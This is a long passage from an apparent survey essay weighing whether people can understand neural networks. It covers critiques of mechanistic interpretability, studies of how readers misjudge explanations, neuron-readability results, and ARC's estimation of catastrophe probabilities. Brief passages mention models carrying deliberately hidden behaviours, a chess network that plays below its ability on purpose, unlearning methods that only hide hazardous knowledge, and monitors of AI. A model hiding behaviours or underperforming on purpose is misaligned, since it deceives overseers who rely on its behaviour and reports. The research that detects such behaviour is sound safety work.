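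One objection is that networks might have simple summaries, as gases do. Nobody can track every atom in a gas, but temperature and pressure are enough to predict how the gas will behave. Lillicrap and Kording reply that the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, while each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. A network's weights resemble brain cells in this respect, since training gives each weight its own value. Lillicrap and Kording do not claim to have proved that a good summary is impossible. They allow that someone might discover a language for describing trained networks or prove that none exists, or that future machines might understand networks that people cannot.

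### The case against mechanistic interpretability

Hendrycks and Hiscott apply similar reasoning to today's language models in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, a billionth of a terabyte. If a paragraph could capture how the model behaves, they argue, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. Researchers can shorten an account by keeping only the main features, but this leaves out the rare cases that no simple rule gets right, which are often the ones where an AI system is dangerous. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, whose experiments with Williams and Lombrozo found that trying to explain things can lead people to overlook exceptions.

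The comparison of file sizes is less persuasive than the point about rare cases. An explanation does not have to replace the model, just as a doctor can explain a fever without describing every cell in the patient's body. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves report that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that some of those terabytes are redundant. But a short account of one behaviour may be little help with the next. The Dallas circuit, for instance, does not show how Claude 3.5 Haiku will respond to an unusual request that nobody has tested.

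Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's past results. Some methods produced much the same pictures after researchers randomised parts of a network. In 2021, researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron in BERT, an early language model, and saw a clear pattern. When they used a different collection of sentences, the neuron responded most strongly to something else. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, used for one task. Those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly, so other parts of the model must have been involved too. In March 2025, Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results. For example, they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

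These are serious failures, although it reflects somewhat well on the researchers that in each case they found the problem by testing their own field's explanations. The failures are a reason not to trust a tidy explanation before anyone has tested it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns so far as "roughly nonexistent" and recommend working from the top down, as meteorologists forecast the weather without tracing every molecule. They favour representation engineering, a method they have used themselves, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a trait such as honesty and then strengthens or weakens them. Their verdict has become harder to defend since May 2025. Researchers have since used a pattern of activations to reveal misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ordinary tests had missed. But this is closer to the top-down work the two recommend than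 to tracing circuits, so it does not answer their doubts about circuits.

The sceptical argument also applies to top-down methods. Somebody has to decide what each pattern means, and the label "honesty" is a very simple story about activity spread across many neurons.

### Neat findings about a microprocessor

Misleading accounts of a system are hard to detect when nobody knows how the system works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by studying a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. The Apple I computer used this processor, and an early Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and mapped its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly. They treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours and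 studied it with methods that neuroscientists use on brains.

One experiment imitated research on brain damage by jamming transistors in the "on" position, one at a time, and checking whether each game still got far enough to draw its first picture. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 186 transistors each stopped only one game. These transistors aren't specialised for a particular game. Each one helps to carry out some simple operation, such as adding binary digits, that a game may or may not need while it starts up. But a neuroscientist who found brain cells with the same effect might conclude that some of them were specialised for Donkey Kong.

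Their other methods also gave results that would look respectable in a paper about the brain.

| What they did | What they found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness | The five that they singled out have no direct role in setting a pixel's brightness |
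| Averaged the activity in different regions of the chip | Rhythms much like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are a by-product of the computation |
| Sorted the transistors in one region by their connections | Several distinct types | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict activity in another | A map of which regions influence which | Some of the links are real, but the map for Pitfall lacks an obvious one |
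| Reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns | Patterns that match the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory | The matches are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

An engineering student would instead say that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, and then fetches another. If the instruction is to add two stored numbers, the arithmetic unit does this with adders, which engineers build from logic gates, which they build from transistors. Jonas and Kording had perfect recordings of every transistor, but none of their analyses recovered this hierarchy. Several of the methods related individual transistors directly to a game or a pixel, skipping the levels in between, where the transistors' functions make sense.

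The study is good evidence that researchers can collect tidy, repeatable findings and still miss how a system works. It does not show that such systems have no readable explanation, because the chip has an excellent one. But a small team designed the chip in modules, so the same may not be true of neural networks, whose circuits nobody designed.

Better experiments might have succeeded. Jonas and Kording explain that jamming transistors would have taught them much more if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running, because they could then have isolated one operation at a time. They could also have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. They blame neuroscientists' current approaches and do not claim that a neuroscientist could never understand the chip.

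Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, describes a possible better attempt. Researchers would vary the voltages on a single transistor and record its output until they knew what it did. They would then study a handful of transistors in the same way, learning to recognise the logic gates, before moving on to larger circuits such as adders. If they also had a wiring diagram, they might arrive at the hierarchy that engineers want.

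Neural network researchers can already run experiments like these, because they can set any activation to any value and rerun the network as often as they like. They have difficulty working out which components belong together. Benster raises the same problem for the brain, since we do not know what its modules are, or even whether we can summarise it as a hierarchy of modules.

### When several mechanisms fit the evidence

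More than one explanation can fit even good data. In *Position*, the statistician Tyler McCormick (2026) calls it "narrative collapse" when someone reports just one of those explanations as settled. McCormick is writing about language models that explain scientific data, but the reasoning applies to anyone who explains a system from its outward behaviour.

Suppose two mechanisms would produce the same observations with the same probabilities, but the right answer to a question, such as what would happen if somebody changed one of the inputs, depends on which one is real. A method that relies only on the observations cannot tell the mechanisms apart, so it must give the answer that is right for the first mechanism with the same probability, p, in both cases. It is therefore wrong with probability 1 − p if the first mechanism is real, and with probability at least p if the second is. One of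 these probabilities must be at least ½, so in the worse case the method does no better than a coin toss, however many observations of the same kind it uses.

McCormick illustrates this with Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas. Mendel crossed plants with round, yellow seeds and plants with wrinkled, green ones, then crossed the offspring with each other. In the next generation, the four combinations of shape and colour appeared in a ratio of about 9:3:3:1. Mendel explained this by hereditary factors that plants receive from both parents. McCormick invents a rival explanation that ignores heredity and treats shape and colour as two independent coin flips, each weighted to give the more common form three times in four. This explanation predicts the same ratio, since ¾ × ¾ = 9/16, ¾ × ¼ = 3/16 and ¼ × ¼ = 1/16.

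Counting more of the same peas could not separate the two explanations, but a different cross could. If a breeder crosses a first-generation plant with one that has wrinkled, green peas, Mendel's theory predicts equal numbers of all four combinations, while the coin-flip explanation still predicts 9:3:3:1.

McCormick also trained small neural networks on simulated peas. Networks trained only on the original kind of cross made similar predictions about it but different predictions about the new one. Among the most accurate networks, the average disagreement about the new cross was 0.095, where 0 means identical predictions. It fell to 0.029 when the training data included labelled examples of other crosses. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the extra data, which included the new cross itself.

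Someone who can see only a neural network's inputs and outputs is like the person counting peas. The made-up loan scores from earlier, for example, would fit more than one computation. Researchers who can look inside the network are better off because they can also intervene on it, which provides one of the kinds of new evidence that McCormick recommends. But they can still settle on an explanation too early, as the first two teams to explain networks trained on abstract algebra seem to have done.

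Scientists settled on single stories long before language models existed, but McCormick worries that these models can now produce such stories quickly and in enormous numbers. Nobody knows how often they do so when the evidence leaves the question open, and McCormick offers no estimate. Readers need to know which causes belong to competing explanations and what evidence would decide between them, so a longer list of causes is not enough. Choosing the simplest explanation is not neutral, because it assumes that the truth is simple. McCormick thinks that people may reasonably assume this, but that they should say so and list the alternatives it excludes.

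### How readers respond to explanations of models

The final step in the sceptical argument is about the people who read explanations. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had first replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average age, 38, as if someone had filled in missing values carelessly. Charts from standard interpretability tools then showed a sudden spike in predicted income at 38.

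Only four of the 11 expressed any doubt about the spike. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants identified 2.5 of six common problems the researchers had prepared, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

The charts correctly showed that the model had learned to predict higher incomes for people aged 38, but the data contained a mistake. Even a faithful explanation can therefore mislead people if they rationalise an odd result instead of investigating it.

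In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues showed about half of them charts with the labels rearranged, so that the least important facts about a person appeared most important. The altered charts made these participants less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were about as willing as the others to deploy it. Few people in either group mentioned any suspicions, and fewer than 6% could accurately describe what the scores on any of the charts measured.

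People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and had less confidence in the model, though the link with confidence was weak (a correlation of −0.27). Kaur and colleagues did not include a group without charts, so their study cannot show that the tools made anyone's judgement worse.

People also struggle to follow explanations written in plain English. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked 80 people with university degrees to read chains of thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer. Two models had written them while solving easy maths problems. In each of 50 questions, readers picked which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one. The researchers found the correct answer by deleting earlier sentences one at a time and having the model write the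 later sentence again.

Readers were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from chance, and nobody scored above 48%. Even when at least half of the readers chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time. Readers scored 37.8% on text from DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9%, which is worse than chance, on text from Qwen-3.

This was a demanding test. In one question, the influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Removing it changed how the model began a later sentence, but may not have affected its final answer. Levy and colleagues also did not try the test on reasoning written by people, so readers might have done just as badly with human reasoning.

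Most other recent experiments measure less directly, by testing whether explanations help people decide when to follow an AI's advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person had a high income. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and most also saw a narrative explanation of it in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People who saw narratives followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The effects were small. Explanation type accounted for about 3% of the variation in how often people followed the AI (a partial eta squared of 0.03) and less than 1% of the variation in accuracy (0.009). The effect on accuracy could easily have been chance.

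In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered difficult questions in three stages. They got 37.0% right on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, while their confidence rose slightly. The explanations did not help. But the researchers had told people that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and they would probably have done much better by always accepting its answer, so too much trust was not their main problem.

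One result more favourable to explanations comes from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), in which 240 people judged the prices of used cars with an AI's help. Explanations increased appropriate reliance, which means accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, but did not make people better at telling the two apart. The AI was right about 75% of the cars, so people could improve simply by agreeing with it more often. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but showing explanations alongside the AI's predictions was no better than showing the predictions alone.

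Charts can mislead people more often than explanations in words do. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where the AI gave a wrong answer that differed from a person's first choice. Written explanations misled people with no experience of AI 73.3% of the time, but experienced users only 36.9% of the time. Bar charts misled the experienced users more often, at 59.0%. The paper did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

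Giving people something to check seems to help. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a language model. People relied more on answers that came with supporting details, whether the answers were right or wrong. When answers came with links to sources, people relied more on the right ones and less on the wrong ones. They also relied less on wrong answers when the supporting details contradicted each other.

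## The case that people can understand neural networks well enough

Researchers who think people can understand neural networks accept that untested explanations can mislead, but they expect interventions to expose the false ones. They disagree about how much such testing will help them understand. Some hope that people could eventually understand nearly everything important a network does. Others expect much less, but think partial explanations are worth having because they are useful.

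### The assumption behind mechanistic interpretability

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give the most careful statement of the ambitious view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They start from the fact that trained networks can handle inputs that were not in their training data. A network that had only memorised its training examples could not do this, so it must have learned some regularity in them, much as one formula for a pendulum gives its position at any moment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi infer that the steps inside the network are already an explanation of what it does, which researchers can extract rather than invent.

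They therefore define a stricter kind of faithfulness than agreement on outputs. An explanation that breaks a calculation into steps is faithful to the extent that its numbers at each step match the network's activations at the corresponding layer. An explanation that describes the wrong method fails this test even if it gets every output right.

An explanation could exist inside a network without people being able to grasp it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the concepts a machine uses with those people have. People might learn some of the concepts they lack with effort or a good translation, but they might never grasp others, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts. If a network's behaviour depended heavily on alien concepts, researchers could record every activation and still not understand that behaviour.

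The strong form of the Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand everything that matters for the behaviour of an intelligent system, provided that the system belongs to a suitable "explanatory complexity class". The weak form is that they can understand most of it. In both forms, people may take as long as they need and use notes, tools and well-written explanations. There is a parallel in the theory of computing: a very simple computer with enough time and memory can run any program that a more elaborate one can. Perhaps minds above some threshold can likewise understand whatever other minds of the same class understand.

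Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on the principle, but they do not argue that the principle is true, and they invite others to prove or refute it. The field aims to explain networks to people, so it will fail if people cannot understand most of what matters in a network. Researchers who joined it to make AI safer should then consider working on something else. This argument seems right if the aim is to understand a whole network. It is less convincing for smaller aims, since someone might find and remove one harmful behaviour without understanding the rest of the network.

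The principle is also too vague to test at present, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the explanatory complexity class for others to define. If someone defined it as the class of systems that people can understand, the principle would be true by definition. The principle also allows unlimited time, but an auditor who has a week to decide whether a model is safe cannot use an explanation that takes a century to read.

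### How to choose between explanations

Even if a readable explanation exists, researchers still have to tell it apart from plausible rivals. In the abstract-algebra case, two teams explained the same kind of network in incompatible ways, and the field had no agreed method for choosing between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) respond in *Evaluating Explanations* with a list of "explanatory virtues", properties they believe make an explanation more likely to be true.

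To count as mechanistic at all, an explanation must be about the network itself and not the software around it. It must also refer to things that really exist in the network, trace causes step by step, and make predictions that could fail. Among explanations that qualify, Ayonrinde and Jaburi give most weight to simplicity, to fruitfulness, which is how well an explanation predicts data that nobody had when they proposed it, and to being hard to vary. An explanation is easy to vary if its supporters can keep patching it to absorb results that contradict it. They make this precise with a score:

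score = log(probability that the explanation gives to the observed data) − complexity of the explanation.

An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score. Suppose a researcher describes a neuron as responding to ships, then finds it responding to a passage about steam engines. Adding "and steam engines" makes the description 20 bits longer, which lowers its score by 20. If the addition also raises the log probability of the observed activations by 50 bits, the score rises by 30 overall and the researcher should keep it. If it raises the log probability by only 5 bits, the score falls by 15 overall, and the addition only patches the description to fit that passage.

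Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "simplicity" to mean something researchers can measure, such as the length of a description, rather than a feeling of neatness. That partly answers the worry raised by the experiments in which people clung to a single cause when two were more likely. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that the field has not settled on a measure, and different measures can rank the same explanations differently. Fruitfulness protects better against rationalisation, because a story built to fit the known facts need not predict new ones.

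Existing methods meet these standards unevenly. Clustering a network's inputs gives a simple summary but doesn't trace causes. Explanations from sparse autoencoders can be too easy to vary, because researchers can always enlarge the dictionary of features, and some features make little difference to the model's behaviour. Circuits do trace causes, but researchers usually study them one at a time and have few general laws about which circuits a network will contain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are most hopeful about compact proofs, which convert an explanation into a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the model. Better explanations give a higher minimum and a proof that takes less computation. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for large models.

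### Are neurons readable after all?

Explanatory Optimism would be easier to believe if people could make sense of the parts of real networks. In autumn 2026, Goodfire published two works arguing that they can. One is an essay that Cammarata presents as a working hypothesis. The other, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is a technical study. Cammarata also co-wrote the study, so it is not an independent check on the essay.

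Cammarata argues against superposition, the idea that crowded networks make unrelated concepts share neurons. If that were so, it would be close to arbitrary which concepts share a neuron, and researchers would have to untangle the network before they could study it. Much of the early evidence for superposition came from InceptionV1, an image network in which hardly any neuron in the last layer made sense. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data, and now finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. The small ones had coarser concepts, not mixtures of unrelated ones. For example, a single neuron covered many kinds of car where a larger network had a separate neuron for each.

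Cammarata also reconsiders a circuit found with Chris Olah in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread across several neurons for dogs. Researchers took it as a standard example of superposition. Cammarata now points out that no later neuron uses that combination, so the network cannot have been storing the car feature there for later use. This retraction deserves some weight because it comes from one of the people who found the original evidence. It removes a reason to believe in superposition but does not show that superposition never happens.

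For language models, the claim rests on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, while 2–4% remain unexplained. The word "pole" comes from how neurons work in most current language models. Instead of taking a single sum, each one multiplies two quantities:

activation = σ(g) × u,

where g and u are different weighted sums of the neuron's inputs, and σ keeps the first factor close to zero when g is well below zero. So g acts as a gate, while u can be positive or negative. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the word's running list. A positive activation pushes the running list in one direction and a negative activation pushes it in the opposite direction, and the two can do different jobs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026)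 counts every neuron as two features for this reason. According to its subtitle, many of the features found by transcoders, which are close relatives of sparse autoencoders, are "neurons in disguise".

These figures are far higher than those from 2023, when an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata credits better tools and newer models. But how many neurons seem interpretable also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another neuron, for the Titanic, seemed to have several unrelated jobs because the tool had looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata then noticed that the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next.

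A sceptic could reply that this is how people rationalise, because a determined person can find a link between almost any two things. Cammarata can answer this for "do it yourself", because anyone who watches the neuron during training can see the order in which its responses appeared, and the story would have been wrong if "do it yourself" had come first. The percentages are harder to defend. Cammarata says they shift with the threshold for ignoring weak activations and with what one counts as a single thing, and asks readers to treat them as a rough guide.

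Tigges and colleagues rely less on human judgement about what belongs together. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each word to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. On every pass through the model, they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore seems to come from its strongest activations, those above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

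They then traced which earlier components drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the neuron's activations by those connections into what they call modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Two passages about different subjects can share a mode if the network processes them in the same way. This is useful for cases like the Titanic neuron, where someone comparing only the subjects of the passages could easily miss what they had in common.

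AI research agents wrote the descriptions by running experiments on each neuron and summarising the results in ordinary language. Tigges and colleagues then tested what a separate judge model could do with each description.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict whether the neuron will fire in a passage, as opposed to random text | 95% accuracy |
| Guess the neuron's strong activations word by word, so that researchers can put the guesses in place of the real values | The guesses repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron |
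| Write new text that makes the neuron fire | The neurons fired more strongly than on anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments |

The writing test is the most impressive, because a description that only summarised known examples would give the judge little help in outdoing them. The first test is easier than it sounds. If a neuron responds to mentions of Colorado, even a vague description such as "American place names" would separate most of its passages from random text. The second test is harder, but it covers only strong activations, which people can describe most precisely.

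Another worry is that a capable agent might write a convincing description of almost anything, so Tigges and colleagues also use random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of many neurons, as a baseline. Good results for neurons count in their favour only to the extent that neurons do better than these mixtures. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do combine unrelated things.

Researchers outside Goodfire have reached similar conclusions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An earlier automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention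 John. A researcher who looked only at the inputs might have concluded that the neuron mixes computer security with the Bible. Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also argues on theoretical grounds that concepts sharing neurons would interfere with one another and create too much noise for the network to calculate reliably. But Linsefors does expect such sharing in the running list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, where saving space matters much more, so readable neurons would not be enough to make that list readable.

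### From neurons to behaviour

Descriptions of individual neurons do not yet explain why a model gave a piece of legal advice or wrote a program in a certain way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi raised this objection to lists of features before the Goodfire studies appeared. They compared researchers who catalogue features to a biologist who names all the beetles in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved or how they interact. Tigges and colleagues go beyond a catalogue by tracing what each neuron is connected to, but someone would still have to combine a great many of these local accounts to explain a long answer.

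*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each word to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In four families of models without a router, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for instance, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number needed still rose, because the larger models have so many more neurons.

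| Family | Smallest and largest model (weights) | Neurons needed per word | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

At five seconds per description, a person would need almost 400 hours to read about the 286,000 neurons involved in a single word. This figure supports the earlier argument about compressibility but does not settle the matter, because most of those neurons may be irrelevant to a researcher's question. The Dallas circuit, for example, accounted for one answer with a handful of features. Still, if the trend continues, larger models will be harder to read in full even if each of their neurons is clear.

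inneratom-ai also dispute how sparse Goodfire's model is. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router chose for each word, but they left untouched a shared expert that processes every word. Once the shared expert counts, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. If researchers rank all the active neurons together, they can stay within the same allowance with 12%. That is still a small share, so the correction weakens the finding without overturning it.

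The router may also explain some of the neatness. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective only on the words that the router sent them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same words with a standard clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet tried this on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. That model's router depends much less on which word it receives, so the explanation may not apply there.

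All of these results also depend on the text that researchers examined. testingthewaters proposes testing descriptions on gibberish, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, developers' hidden instructions to their models, and prompts written to get around safety training. An explanation should also tell researchers more about what the model will do than they could learn by reading the prompt. This is a fair demand, but the average loss can't show whether an explanation meets it, because a 2.9% rise could mean slightly worse predictions everywhere, or near-perfect predictions on most text and complete failure on a few rare passages.

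Even a full account of a model would not fully explain the systems built around models, which are what people mostly deal with. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that such a system may use tools, repeat its calculations many times or pass work among several models. Someone who understood each model might still be unable to predict the system, just as studying one bird may not explain how a flock moves.

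### Concepts that people lack

The models in these studies learned from human writing, so it is not very surprising that many of their neurons' concepts have names. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero is a harder case because it learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not already have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

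The researchers defined a concept as a pattern of activations that separates AlphaZero's chosen line of play from the alternatives it rejected. They then filtered the patterns in two ways. To find new concepts, they kept patterns more typical of AlphaZero's own games than of games between people. To find teachable ones, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept and checked whether it chose better moves in other positions of the same kind.

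Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. They learned from examples alone, since Schut and colleagues had no verbal descriptions of the concepts to give them.

This is the best evidence that people can acquire a machine's concepts, though four players are too few to rule out ordinary practice as the cause of their improvement. The filters also removed any concept that the weaker program could not learn, so the experiment does not show how many of these more alien concepts AlphaZero has. And a player may learn to choose better moves without being able to explain why they are better. If asked for a reason, the grandmasters might confabulate, as the chess players in the studies by Bilalić and colleagues did about their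 own search.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, so a familiar word such as "honest" may fit a machine's concept badly. They propose coining new words. To add a word to a model's vocabulary, a researcher leaves the existing weights unchanged and trains only the list of numbers that represents the word, using examples of what it should mean. People can then use the word in ordinary prompts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim made one word that controls the length of a model's responses and another that makes them more varied.

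Both of these words express human ideas that people wanted a model to follow. Creating words for machine concepts that people need to learn is still mainly a proposal, and a new word could give a false sense of understanding. Someone who finds that a made-up word reliably changes a model's answers can use it to control the model, but may know no more than before about what the word stands for. Together with the chess experiment, this work suggests that people's present vocabulary does not set a fixed limit on what they can understand about machines, though it cannot show that there is no limit.

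### Explanations justified by what people can do with them

The modest view is that scientists can learn from post-hoc explanations without knowing a model's full mechanism, as long as they treat the explanations as approximations and test them. This view does not depend on where the limits of human explanations lie. Oh argues for it in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), using examples from biomedical research. A model might predict which patients have a disease, and a post-hoc explanation might suggest that it relies on a certain protein, which biologists can then investigate in the laboratory.

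In a case like this, an unfaithful explanation can still be useful, because the biologists want to know about the disease. The model is only a source of ideas, and the laboratory result provides the evidence. Oh's defence works less well for questions about the model itself. The rejected loan applicant wants to know what caused the rejection, and no experiment on the outside world can answer that.

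How faithful an explanation has to be also depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a saying from the field, "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". They conclude that guaranteeing the safety of a critical system requires a very precise explanation, while a rougher one may be enough to monitor a model or steer its behaviour.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved towards this view after a disappointing attempt to detect harmful messages with sparse autoencoders. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared autoencoders with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on a model's activations. The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of message absent from its training data. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature was much worse, and one that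 used about 20 did well on familiar kinds of message but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information.

The features had looked meaningful to people, and the team learned how much the features missed only when it compared them with something simpler. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues turned this lesson into a strategy. They urged researchers to start with a problem that matters for safety, choose a task that stands in for it and has a measurable result, and try simple methods before complicated ones. The strategy does not require a complete explanation. Their main example of success, the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, depended on understanding one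 thing about the model well enough to change it.

Anthropic's team came to a similar position a year later. Lindsey gave two main reasons in December 2026: a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and turning activations into text was proving feasible. Anthropic was already running monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Its researchers still pursue explanations that people can read, but they have put less effort into explaining everything and more into tools that produce readable text quickly. This makes it more important to know whether the text is true.

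Neurons can also be judged by how useful they are. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, then used them without further training. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model. They also helped show that most of the tested methods for making models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

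This last result is a problem for anyone who defends readable explanations only by their usefulness. A trained classifier can detect harmful text without revealing how the model represents harm. If such a classifier works better than a readable method, an engineer who cares only about results has no reason to prefer the readable one.

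## The case that analysis need not be readable by people

Some researchers would drop the requirement that people can read the explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), headed by Paul Christiano, wants algorithms that predict a network's behaviour from its weights, including in situations that never came up in testing. Its researchers expect the structure inside large networks to be too complicated for people to understand fully. ARC's *Competing with sampling* therefore proposes formal-language explanations that may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. An algorithm would use the explanation to estimate, for example, the probability that the network produces a dangerous output.

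Dropping the requirement that people can read an analysis would remove one danger of narrative explanations, because nobody could accept an explanation just for sounding right. Researchers would judge the analysis by how accurate its estimates are and how much computation they take. They would also get numbers instead of reasons, whereas the tools Anthropic now favours turn activations into text. In the discussion that followed Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC considered a chess network that has learned to play below its ability in certain situations. ARC's tools would never output a statement that the network was doing this, but if a researcher used them to estimate its chance of winning, the estimate would be lower in those situations than in others.

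### Why structure can beat sampling

Suppose developers have a program that labels each of a model's outputs 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The average label over all the inputs the model might receive is then the probability of a catastrophe. Developers could estimate this probability by running the model on random inputs and averaging the labels, but if a catastrophe happens on only one input in a trillion, even a billion samples will almost certainly contain none.

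In an example from the Alignment Research Center, the program outputs 1 only when three conditions hold at once. Each holds for one input in a million, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent, so the chance of one does not depend on the others. The probability of a catastrophe is therefore

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Someone who only counted catastrophes would need about 10¹⁸ samples to expect one. If they knew about the three conditions, they could instead estimate the probability of each with about a million samples and multiply the results, using about 3 million samples in total. These estimates would be rough, because each count would average only about one hit, but the saving would be similarly large for precise estimates.

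The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If a trigger present in one input in a billion caused all three at once, the true probability would be a billion times higher than the estimate, and three million samples would probably not include the trigger. A wrong explanation can therefore do as much harm in a formal language as in English, and ARC needs a standard for how accurate the estimates have to be.

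### The matching sampling principle

The standard that ARC chose is sampling itself. Its matching sampling principle is a conjecture that, for any type of network, an algorithm that reasons from the network's structure can do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation, provided that it receives a suitable explanation. The precise version uses these symbols:

- θ is the network's weights.
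- x is a random input, and c is a context, a second input that fixes which question the researchers are asking.
- π is the explanation, which can be at most about as long as θ.
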